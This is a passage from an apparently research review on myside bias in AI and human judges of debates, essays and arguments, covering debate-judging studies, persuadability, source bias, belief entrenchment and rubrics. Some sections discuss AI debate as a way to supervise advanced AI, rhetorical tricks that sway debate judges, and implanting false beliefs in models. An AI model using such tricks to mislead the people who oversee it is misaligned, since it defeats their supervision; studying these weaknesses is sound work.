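Myside bias in the judge could produce the same result. Language models often share opinions, so a debater that argues for its own belief will often be arguing for the judge's belief too. The researchers didn't measure the judge's opinions, but its verdicts suggest that it had some. On average, 84.5 percent of its verdicts on a question went to the same side, even though the debaters kept swapping sides. The researchers also suspect that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. But one side may also have been easier to defend,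 since some of the dilemmas had a fairly obvious answer. Asking the judge for its opinions beforehand would have helped separate these explanations.

The researchers then asked GPT-5-chat to compare the arguments each model had written for its own belief with those it had written against it. GPT-5-chat judged that the arguments against the model's belief were clearer and more relevant and cited more evidence. If GPT-5-chat shared the models' beliefs, it was favouring arguments it disagreed with, the opposite of myside bias. The researchers note that lying takes people more effort than telling the truth and often leads to more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this applies to AI.

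The two results suggest that a judge should be tested on the task it will be used for. A model that rates clarity and evidence fairly might still pick the winner of a debate based on its own opinion. But the results came from different judges, so they don't show that a single model can prefer one side's conclusion and the other side's arguments.

When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. In Baccini and Hartmann's model of myside bias, a judge with no opinion would instead favour the first speaker. The second speaker here had the last word and could answer everything the first had said, so part of the advantage may have been deserved.

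### How far arguments move a model

A judge with a strong myside bias should be hard to persuade with arguments against its opinion. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested nine models on this, using 107 controversial issues and about a thousand arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They asked each model to pick a side without seeing any arguments, and then after seeing arguments for only one side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each. Five models answered on all the issues, and the other four answered on ten issues where those five had disagreed.

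At the start, the models often consistently favored one side, picking it at least 95 percent of the time in 39 percent of the combinations of model and issue. But the arguments changed their answers substantially on many issues. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law every time. When it also read one argument for the law, it opposed the law only 6.7 percent of the time. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models also reversed their political positions after reading arguments against those positions.

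This is hard to reconcile with a bias that makes a model dismiss everything it disagrees with. But it doesn't show that the models weigh arguments well, because a model that followed whatever it had just read would also change its answers easily. Triedman and Shmatikov describe their measure of open-mindedness as a measure of how easily someone could manipulate a model's opinions. In a few cases the arguments backfired, as when Llama 3.1 8B became 12 percentage points more favourable to a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against it.

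Before reading any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. After reading three arguments for removal and one against, it supported removal 93 percent of the time. After reading one for and three against, it opposed removal only 59 percent of the time. The arguments for removal may have been better, since nobody had matched the two sides for quality. But if the arguments were equally good, the model favored removal when weighing them, even though its initial answers showed no preference.

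Refusing to give an opinion didn't guarantee neutrality either. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83 percent of the time, but it stopped refusing once the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. A developer who tested it only with direct questions could have thought it took no position on gun control.

All five models tested on the full set also tended to choose the "pro" side, doing so on 58 to 79 percent of issues. If a test always made the left-wing position the proposal, this tendency could look like a left-wing lean.

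### Ratings that change when a source is named

Germani and Spitale tested whether language models rate an argument differently depending on its stated source. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 controversial topics, or 4,800 in all. The same four models then rated how far they agreed with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt gave no source, and in the other nine it attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, or a language model.

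When no source was given, average agreement was generally above 90 percent. The clearest exception was Taiwan, where DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok's statements was only 56 percent. In the University of Zurich's announcement, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale concludes that there is no ideological war between language models. But high agreement doesn't show that the models are unbiased, because four models with the same lean would also agree with each other. Models also wrote all the statements, so the collection probably contained few views that models tend to reject.

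Ratings fell when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person from China". DeepSeek, a Chinese model, lowered its ratings the most, by about 6 points across all topics and 24 points on international politics. Grok's ratings on international politics fell by 14 points, o3-mini's by 3, and Mistral's by 5, though Mistral's drop could be due to chance. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people.

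In one example that suggests what went wrong, DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Collins and Hahn showed that a surprising claim can be a good reason to doubt its source. But this statement was an argument for a political position and didn't depend on the author's word, so the author's nationality was a poor reason to reject it completely.

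The experiment measured agreement, so it doesn't show that naming a source would change a score for argument quality. *Poli-Bias* offers some evidence that a more structured task is less prone to this kind of bias. Its judges scored set criteria and had to support their scores with quotations, and hiding the names of the countries they were comparing had only a minor effect. But these judges were different models from those in the agreement experiment, so the structure of the task may not be the reason the effect was minor.

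Removing names before grading may not be enough to prevent this bias, because an essay can reveal its author's background, for instance by describing military service in a particular country.

### The Martingale Score

Many AI judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which could either correct a hasty first opinion or strengthen it. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to tell which of these happens without knowing the right answer.

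The method relies on a consequence of Bayes' rule, which is that a rational reasoner can't expect further thought to raise or lower its belief on average. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 70 percent, and further reasoning will move that to either 90 or 40 percent. If 70 percent was the right starting point, the probability should rise to 90 six times in ten and fall to 40 four times in ten, so that the average change is zero. If it rises nine times in ten, the model should have started at 85 percent.

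Across many questions, then, the prior belief of a well-calibrated reasoner shouldn't predict the direction in which the belief changes. He and colleagues test this by fitting a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

The Martingale Score, M, should be close to zero. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with beliefs that start low, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. Baccini and Hartmann's biased judge would tend to have a positive score, because she treats even an irrelevant remark as support for what she already believes.

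The researchers tested six models on forecasts of future events, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated how strongly each step of the reasoning supported the claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people did the same for a small sample, and their estimates correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72.

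When the models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for the conference papers and 0.10 for the opinions from Reddit, many of which were about values. With an M of 0.10, two beliefs that start at 80 and 20 percent move about 6 points further apart at each step, which can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

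The results were more mixed when two copies of a model debated each other. For forecasts, M was positive in 6 of 18 combinations, and none of the scores was statistically significant. For the Reddit opinions, it was positive in 17 of 18, though only 4 were significant. For the conference papers, it was positive in all 18, and 11 were significant. Debate therefore seems to have prevented entrenchment on forecasts, but there is little sign that it did so on questions that depend more on judgement.

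Entrenchment also seems to be associated with mistakes. Among the forecasts, combinations with scores further from zero tended to make worse predictions. The researchers didn't find this for the conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of whether a paper deserved to be accepted.

A model can get a positive score because its first answer was too cautious, even if it doesn't dismiss unwelcome evidence in its later reasoning. If it starts by estimating 60 percent when it has grounds for 90, it will become more confident as it reasons, and its score will be positive. Errors in measuring beliefs push the score down and can hide some entrenchment, because if GPT-4o's first estimate is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower.

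The study also focused on how models engage with their own reasoning and didn't have them search for outside evidence. An AI judge in a debate keeps receiving arguments from other people or systems, and *MILLSTONE* suggests that these can change a model's position substantially. The study's finding is most relevant after the judge has read everything and is thinking about its verdict. If it starts with a slight preference, more thinking may make it more confident but no more accurate.

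### Agreement with human ratings

Developers often validate an AI judge by checking that it agrees with people. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests 12 models by how well they reproduce human rankings of arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet used 15,000 pairs of arguments that a crowd of people had already rated. They showed each pair in both orders to a small and a larger version of Google's Gemma 4. The smaller model contradicted itself or declared a tie on 34 percent of the pairs, and the larger one on 11 percent. On the remaining pairs, the smaller model chose the crowd's favourite 79 percent of the time and the larger one 80 percent.

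Agreement was about 95 percent where the crowd's preference was strongest, but only 55 to 57 percent where it was weakest. A lean in the crowd also matters most for these close pairs. Suppose two opposing arguments are equally good, and 70 percent of the crowd supports the first one's conclusion. If people approve of 80 percent of arguments for their own side and 50 percent of arguments for the other, the first argument gets 71 percent approval and the second gets 59 percent, so the crowd favours the first. A fair AI judge would choose the first argument only half the time and appear inaccurate, while a judge with the crowd's lean would always choose it and appear perfect.

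Comparisons with experts have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) defines bias in an AI judge of research as a tendency to score some topics higher or lower than human experts do. But experts also give lower scores to qualitative research, and the paper says it may be a philosophical question whether that is a bias. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human markers' scores on one set of essays correlated at 0.71 with the essays' length. Longer essays may be better, but a model trained to match those scores would learn to reward length either way.

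An AI judge's agreement with human raters is still worth checking, because a judge that disagrees with a clear majority about which argument is better is probably making mistakes. To find out whether the judge is fair, developers would need to know the raters' own opinions on the issue. They could then give supporters and opponents equal weight, or use only the pairs of arguments on which both groups preferred the same one.

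Checking that a judge is consistent isn't enough to show that it is accurate. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller model on its own verdicts about moral arguments. After training, the model changed its answer to ambiguous moral dilemmas in 7 percent of cases when they reversed the order of the options, down from 14 percent. But its accuracy at choosing the correct moral of a fable fell slightly, from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

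### The missing test with essays

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which AI graders score essays that differ only in political position. Such an experiment would give the most direct evidence to a school that wants to use an AI judge.

The closest experiment varied writing style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 argumentative answers on social topics, then rewrote each one with grammatical errors, in informal language, or with the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore grammar and style. Llama still scored the informal versions an average of 1.9 points lower than the originals, and Qwen scored them 1.2 points lower. Scores for mathematics and programming answers fell little or not at all.

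These penalties are 21 and 13 percent of the scale, about as large as the own-side gaps in several of the laboratory experiments with people. Some of the penalty may be fair, because an essay is harder than a sum to rewrite in slang without weakening the argument. But if a model does penalise informal style, it could have a political lean without favouring any political position, simply because one side's supporters write less formally than the other's.

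To test the effect of political position, researchers could reorder an essay's sentences to make left-wing and right-wing versions, as Deans-Browne and Singmann did with short arguments. The test would also need stronger and weaker essays, and topics on which the model's opinions aren't all left-wing or all right-wing.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) describes another check. The judge first compares short arguments for two opposing positions, then compares the positions alone, each reduced to a word such as "yes" or "no". If it prefers the same position both times, the position itself may be influencing its choice between the arguments.

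The test needs many topics, because grading the same pair of essays many times would add little. A model tends to repeat its scores, and any difference in quality between the two essays would remain. If the difference in quality within pairs has a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale, researchers would need about 90 topics for an 80 percent chance of detecting an own-side gap of 0.3 points. A model could grade those essays in minutes, so most of the work would be writing pairs that supporters and opponents both accept as equally good.

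## Human and AI judges given the same debates

Researchers have directly compared human and AI judges on debates, but not on essays. Two teams had people and AI models judge AI debates about the same factual claims, and recorded or assigned the judges' beliefs beforehand. Their conclusions seem to conflict. One team thinks AI judges with human-like personas could supervise advanced AI, while the other finds that debate corrects people's mistakes but mostly fails to help weaker AI models.

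### People judging claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One false claim was that eye protection had no effect on transmission in observational studies.

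Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The judge then answered again. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
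|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved each group's accuracy by about 7 points. The paper's abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare final accuracy after debate with that after consultancy. The mainstream figure is larger mainly because consultancy misled mainstream judges.

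Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultancies. For sceptics, the rates calculated from the published totals are about 11 percent and 15 percent, and their overall pattern of answer changes didn't differ significantly between debate and consultancy.

The judges gave up their first answer 60 percent of the time when a consultant argued against it. They did so 75 percent of the time when the consultant was right and 51 percent when the consultant was wrong. The main danger of consultancy here seems to have been that people believed a persuasive adviser, which is a different problem from myside bias.

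Debate also made the judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because some judges gave confidence ratings as low as 20, which makes little sense as a probability when a coin toss would be right half the time.

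Debate corrected 62 percent of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence (40 or less), but only 33 percent of those held with high confidence (70 or more).

The comparison with consultancy probably makes debate look better than it is. All 68 people took part in the consultancies, which came first. For the debates, the researchers kept 51 of them, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This doesn't undermine the 7-point gain within the debates, but that gain was measured only in this selected group, who had already practised.

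### Equal accuracy can hide opposite biases

Mainstream and sceptical judges were almost equally accurate both before and after debate, so their similar accuracy afterwards doesn't show that debate removed the effect of their beliefs.

Suppose mainstream judges wrongly accept claims that exaggerate the danger of the virus, and sceptics wrongly accept claims that play it down. If each group gets 30 percent of the claims wrong, the two groups are equally accurate even though both are biased. To detect the bias, researchers would have to label each claim by the side it favours and compare the two groups' verdicts on the same claims. Rahman and colleagues split accuracy by the judges' beliefs but not by the side each claim favoured, so their results don't measure the own-side gap.

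The published totals imply that debate corrected 43 percent of mainstream judges' wrong answers and 46 percent of sceptics', so sceptics were about as open to correction, at least on claims this specific. Many of the claims may not have involved the judges' broader convictions, though. Someone can distrust vaccines, for example, and have no firm opinion on whether air conditioning spreads droplets.

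### AI judges of the COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues then had AI models judge the same claims as people. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was right 70.7 percent of the time. Both were practically as accurate as people, who had been right 70.1 percent of the time.

The researchers also used persona prompting, in which they told GPT-4o to judge as one of the human participants. They gave it that person's age, politics, religion and other traits, along with yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. With a persona, its accuracy rose to 78.5 percent. This is strange if the persona was meant to reproduce a person's biases, since the people themselves were less accurate.

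Part of the explanation may be that the 78.5 percent comes from debates in which the debaters also knew the persona and were told to use it to their advantage. When they didn't know it, accuracy was 77.3 percent. That figure is fairer to compare with the accuracy of human judges, because the debaters knew nothing about them.

The judge with a persona also had extra instructions about evidence, such as to challenge claims without a proper citation and to count evidence as verified only if it came with a link. The debaters in that version had stricter rules on citing evidence too. Any of these changes could have improved accuracy. A fair test would add the persona and leave the rest of the prompts unchanged.

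There is also little sign that the personas made GPT-4o judge debates like the people they described. It reached the same verdict as its human counterpart in 66.1 percent of debates with a persona and 67.9 percent without one. But in consultancy, a persona raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 percent. Rahman and colleagues don't report the AI judges' accuracy separately for mainstream and sceptical personas, so the 78.5 percent figure doesn't establish that an AI judge with sceptical beliefs overcame them.

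Judges could ask questions, so the AI judges and the people didn't read identical transcripts. A judge who asks better questions gets a more useful debate. It is reasonable to include that skill when comparing them as judges, but it makes differences in how they weigh arguments harder to isolate.

### People judging little-known science

Carro and colleagues (2026) designed better experiments for measuring the effect of prior beliefs. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes, and wrote a true and a false general statement about each. For each development, they then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements, one true and one false in each pair, so that someone who believed the false general statement would tend to choose the false specific one.

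For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft would probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They would find it more plausible that the government funded some research and gave up, which was the false alternative.

In total, 507 people took part, including those in the panel experiments. Each judged only one topic, so earlier debates couldn't influence them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, each writing up to 100 words per round. The judges read the finished debate and could not ask questions.

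In the main experiment with single judges, 92 people answered a question, read a debate about it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the consultancy experiment, the accuracy of 80 people fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

Accuracy rose after debate from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among people who believed the true general statement, and from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among those who believed the false one. The gap between the groups narrowed from about 42 points to 26. If debate had removed the influence of prior beliefs, the groups would have ended up equally accurate. The groups were small, and neither improvement was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

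The group with false general beliefs improved more mainly because it had more wrong answers to correct. Debate corrected 13 of its 36 wrong answers (36 percent) and 6 of the other group's 18 (33 percent). Strong myside bias should have made people with a false general belief harder to correct, because the true answer contradicted more of what they thought. There is no sign of such a strong bias here, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

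These were also beliefs that few people would care much about. Before the debate, the judges' average confidence in their answers was only 58 out of 100. Someone who is happy to be corrected about supersonic aircraft may still resist a good argument about abortion.

### AI judges without an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several AI models, some of which had no instructions about what to believe. The table compares people with the five larger models. The last two columns, derived from the published results, show the share of wrong answers that judges corrected after the debate and the share of right answers that they abandoned.

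| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 63% | 6% |

People's accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount, but GPT-5.2 was the only one of the five models whose accuracy changed significantly. The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. That fairly describes the change in overall accuracy, but the models had much less room to improve, since a judge that starts at 92 percent can't gain 16 points.

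Three of the five models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did, and GPT-4o corrected a slightly smaller share. These percentages are rough, because each model made only 14 to 30 mistakes, and most questions appeared twice with the arguments in a different order. The models' few mistakes may also have been on harder questions. Still, these results give little reason to think that AI judges in general stick to their first answers more than people do.

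Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, abandoning 17 right answers and correcting only 5 wrong ones. Strong myside bias does not explain this result, because a judge with that bias would have kept most of its first answers and, in this case, been more accurate.

Three small open models lost accuracy after debate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Much of this loss came from the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83 percent of the time when the correct side came first and 42 percent when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68 and 27 percent. A preference for whichever argument comes first can reduce accuracy as much as a bias towards one's own side.

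### Beliefs written into the prompt

The models already knew most of the answers, so few of them started with a mistake that debate could correct. To get around this, Carro and colleagues told some models what to believe. Half of these judges had the true general statement in their prompt, and half had the false one. In this setup, the results look much worse for AI.

| Judge | True belief | False belief | Gap in points |
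|---|---|---|---|
| People, with their own beliefs | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 42 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78 → 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 70 → 94 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 72 → 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 93 → 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 93 → 80 |

Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 13.1 to 8.1 percent is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise and GPT-5.2's fall are. Debate therefore moved some models with a false belief towards the truth and at least one further from it, but every model remained far less accurate than people who held a false belief of their own.

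The instructions may explain much of this. The prompt that assigned the belief included an instruction to respond "authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". After the debate, the model was told, "You must take into account your previously stated belief when making your judgment." It was also told to use only that belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge. It could revise its judgement if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

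The human judges had no such instructions, so they read the debate and answered the question again using anything they knew. Choosing the answer that fits the assumption is a sensible way for a model to follow the prompt if it has to assume that supersonic aircraft don't exist and is then given two equally confident debaters with no sources it can check. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may seem to conflict, and that the results may partly reflect how models handle this conflict.

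GPT-5.2 looks especially likely to have been obeying its prompt. Without an assigned belief, the model became more accurate after reading the debates, so they evidently contained useful information. When the prompt assigned it a belief, the debates moved its answers closer to that belief, making it almost perfectly accurate if the belief was true and nearly always wrong if it was false.

The debates may have helped the judge do this. Carro and colleagues required each debater to base its arguments on the matching general statement. For instance, the debater defending the false answer about American policy had to argue as if nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Before the debate, the judge had to work out for itself which specific answer went with its assigned belief, but during the debate a debater spelled out the connection.

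The models' answers also followed their assigned beliefs more closely than people's answers followed their real ones. Before any debate, people's specific answers matched their general beliefs 67 percent of the time across the human experiments, compared with 87 percent for models with a belief in the prompt. Even if the models in some sense believed what the prompt said, they didn't start from the same position as the people.

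### Whether a model believes its prompt

Other research gives more reason to doubt that a prompt creates a belief like a person's. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried several ways to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model used these false facts in related tasks and defended them under pressure, and whether the facts looked like real knowledge in its internal activity.

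A persuasive prompt passed only the first of these tests. The model used the false temperature when writing code for an oven, but it often gave up a false fact when another model argued against it over four turns. Its internal activity also differed between the false facts and things it knew.

This differs from the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, whose assigned beliefs survived a debate. Those judges were different models, and they also heard from someone defending the assigned belief and had instructions to take that belief into account. The contrast is at least consistent with the idea that the instructions kept the belief in place.

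Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, treats false facts in its prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions, only 9 percent of its responses acted on the false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. When the model did go along with a false fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, so it was reasoning from a premise that someone had supplied.

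Training can produce something closer to a belief. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on thousands of invented documents that treated a false claim as true. The model then usually defended the claim in debate, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge. Giving debates to a judge trained this way would better test whether AI models can overcome a mistaken belief.

Carro and colleagues also tried altering the internal activity of their three small models, instead of prompting them, so that they answered more like a chosen character. On its own, this barely gave Llama and Qwen the false beliefs, and Gemma lost some of its correct knowledge. Researchers do not yet have an easy way to give a model a human-like prior belief without changing other things about it.

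The results without an assigned belief are more relevant to someone deciding whether to replace a human judge with an AI. A school, for example, would worry about the opinions its AI grader already has, and tests that assign a belief don't measure those. The school also wouldn't tell the grader to believe something false. The results with an assigned belief matter more to anyone who plans to use personas to imitate a range of human judges.

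### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when the two studies are compared on the same measure. Rahman and colleagues emphasise their AI judges' accuracy after a debate, while Carro and colleagues emphasise how much a debate changed their judges' accuracy. After the debates, all five of the larger models without an assigned belief were 79 to 96 percent accurate, compared with 58 percent for people. The two teams therefore agree that an AI judge can match or beat untrained people on factual questions.

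The topic also affects how human and AI judges compare. In both studies, GPT-4o judged debates without a persona or an assigned belief. It was right 69.8 percent of the time about COVID-19, nearly the same as people (70.1 percent), but 84.8 percent of the time about little-known science, 27 points more than people (57.6 percent). People had lived through the pandemic and heard a lot about it, whereas the scientific facts were obscure to them but were probably in the model's training data.

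The debaters also differed in what they could cite. Rahman and colleagues gave theirs web pages, including some with misinformation supporting the wrong side. The researchers easily found plenty of factual sources, but often had to search unreliable websites for the misinformation. The honest debater may therefore have had better evidence to cite, and a judge could notice this without opening the links. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no sources, so a judge had less evidence to judge by when both sides sounded equally sure.

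The debaters in the COVID-19 study were also copies of GPT-4o, like the main AI judge. Claude Opus 4.5 was generally more capable than the models that judged its debates, and may have been better at making a false answer convincing. That might partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and the small models abandoned right answers, though the researchers didn't vary the debaters to test this.

The results seem to conflict most for AI judges with human-like beliefs, but the prompts were very different. In the COVID-19 study, a sceptical persona had a list of opinions that often didn't settle the claim under debate. It was told to be "analytical and objective", but not to base its verdict on those opinions. In the science debates, the judge had to take into account false beliefs that directly supported the wrong answer. It is not surprising that the COVID-19 prompts did little harm and the science prompts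 did a lot.

These differences could explain the conflicting conclusions, but nobody has tested them one at a time. A simple experiment would have the same model judge the same debates with both kinds of prompt.

### From factual claims to values and policy

Both teams chose questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues explain that studying subjective questions would need different measures, such as bias and fairness, and they plan to do this in a separate paper. Applying their results to moral and political questions is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to be cautious about it.

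A debater can sometimes settle a factual question with one fact. If Concorde carried passengers for years, then supersonic passenger aircraft existed, whatever the judge thought before. Rahman and colleagues found that presenting conflicting evidence was by far the debaters' most common way of persuading. Evidence is less able to settle a question such as whether the state should make vaccination compulsory. Two judges could agree on how many lives compulsory vaccination would save and still disagree about whether saving them justifies the loss of freedom.

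The results are more likely to apply to the factual parts of a political dispute, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. But people may care more about these questions than about supersonic aircraft, and the evidence on them is less clear. The COVID-19 study is a closer comparison because its subject was politically heated, but its judges were harder to correct when they were confident.

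No published study seems to give human and AI judges the same debates on contested moral or political questions and separate their verdicts by prior belief. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used debates on subjective questions but had no human judges. It suggests, as a next step, measuring judges' beliefs and testing whether debate reduces the influence of those beliefs.

Two other studies compare or combine human and AI judges, but neither fills the gap. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), people and AI models rated the quality of debate speeches. Several of the stronger models rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by expert human debaters. On average, Qwen-72B scored human speeches about the same as people did, but it scored an older AI system's speeches almost two points lower than people did. Human and AI judges can therefore prefer different writing, regardless of which side it supports.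 This difference matters less when AI systems write both sides of a debate, unless one side's style suits the judge better.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The judges had no prior stake in the stories, so this weakness is separate from myside bias and could add to it.

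That study used AI models only to filter the debates. The researchers showed each debate to six models and kept a trick only if it moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Because every remaining trick had already worked on at least one AI judge, the study does not allow a fair comparison of how easily people and models are fooled.

A study of contested questions could combine the best parts of these designs. Equal numbers of supporters and opponents would read the same finished debates as the AI judges, in both orders. The researchers would ask all the judges, human and AI, for their opinions well beforehand, give them the same instructions, and assign no beliefs to the models. Nobody could score the verdicts for accuracy, but comparing supporters' verdicts with opponents' would directly measure the human own-side gap. With enough topics,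 the researchers could also tell whether the AI's verdicts followed its own opinions, leaned towards one political side, or did neither.

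## Tests of rubrics, instructions and panels of judges

Most of the human judges described so far worked alone, with no marking scheme and little guidance. A school or an AI developer could organize human judging better than that. An AI judge that is fairer than one untrained reader may be less fair than graders who mark anonymous essays with a rubric, or than a panel with equal numbers from both sides. Better prompts or voting can also make AI judges fairer, though a remedy that works on people may not work on models.

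### Telling people to be fair

The easiest remedy is to ask judges to be objective, but this doesn't seem to be enough. The researchers in Finland asked their participants to be objective, but the participants still favoured fallacious arguments for their own side.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible with a more specific instruction to consider the opposite. A judge following the specific instruction might ask whether she would have found a study as convincing if its result had gone the other way. The paper reports two experiments with 150 participants, one about new evidence on social issues and the other about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, the instruction to consider the opposite corrected the bias more.

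Participants who only wanted to please the researchers should have responded more to the instruction to be fair than to the instruction to consider the opposite, because the first makes the desired result more obvious. The finding also fits Edwards and Smith's explanation of the bias. If people look for flaws mainly in arguments they dislike, telling them to be fair doesn't give them anything new to look for, whereas considering the opposite makes them examine the arguments they like.

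*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who consider an alternative may just split the difference between the two possibilities, or feel less certain and choose a middle answer. The instruction might then shrink the own-side gap without making the judge any better. For example, if the gap fell from 1.2 points to 0.6 and the effect of argument quality fell from 1.0 to 0.5, agreement would still matter 1.2 times as much as quality. An experiment would have to vary the quality of the arguments to rule this out.

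Later tests of such remedies have had inconsistent results. In experiments about the Affordable Care Act, practising scientific reasoning reduced the bias only when people were also told directly to apply those skills to the evidence in front of them. Timing may also matter. In an experiment on racial bias, mock jurors were less biased when they heard corrective instructions before the evidence rather than after it. A debate judge should therefore probably get her instructions before the first speech.

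### Rubrics and anonymous marking

The best evidence for rubrics comes from an experiment on race that David Quinn, an education researcher, ran and described in Education Next. He showed 1,549 American teachers a short piece of writing about a weekend, supposedly by a boy in second grade. The two versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one, suggesting that the boy was Black, and Connor in the other, suggesting that he was white.

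Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale, from far below grade level to far above it, that didn't explain what each level required. About 35 percent rated the "Connor" version at grade level or above, compared with 30 percent for the "Dashawn" version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. The same teachers then used a four-level rubric that asked only how well the boy recounted an event. About 37 percent gave each version one of the top two ratings, and the gap almost disappeared.

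The teachers' racial attitudes, as measured by a reaction-time test and a questionnaire, didn't predict how biased their grades were. Quinn suggests that, at least in the short term, changing the grading task may help more than current forms of anti-bias training.

The size of the rubric's effect is uncertain. If about half the teachers saw each version, a gap of 4.7 points is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. The rubric also had fewer levels than the first scale, and Quinn can't rule out that this affected the result. He notes that the teachers graded one simple text with no time limit, and that earlier research suggests rubrics don't make grading more reliable unless teachers are trained to use them.

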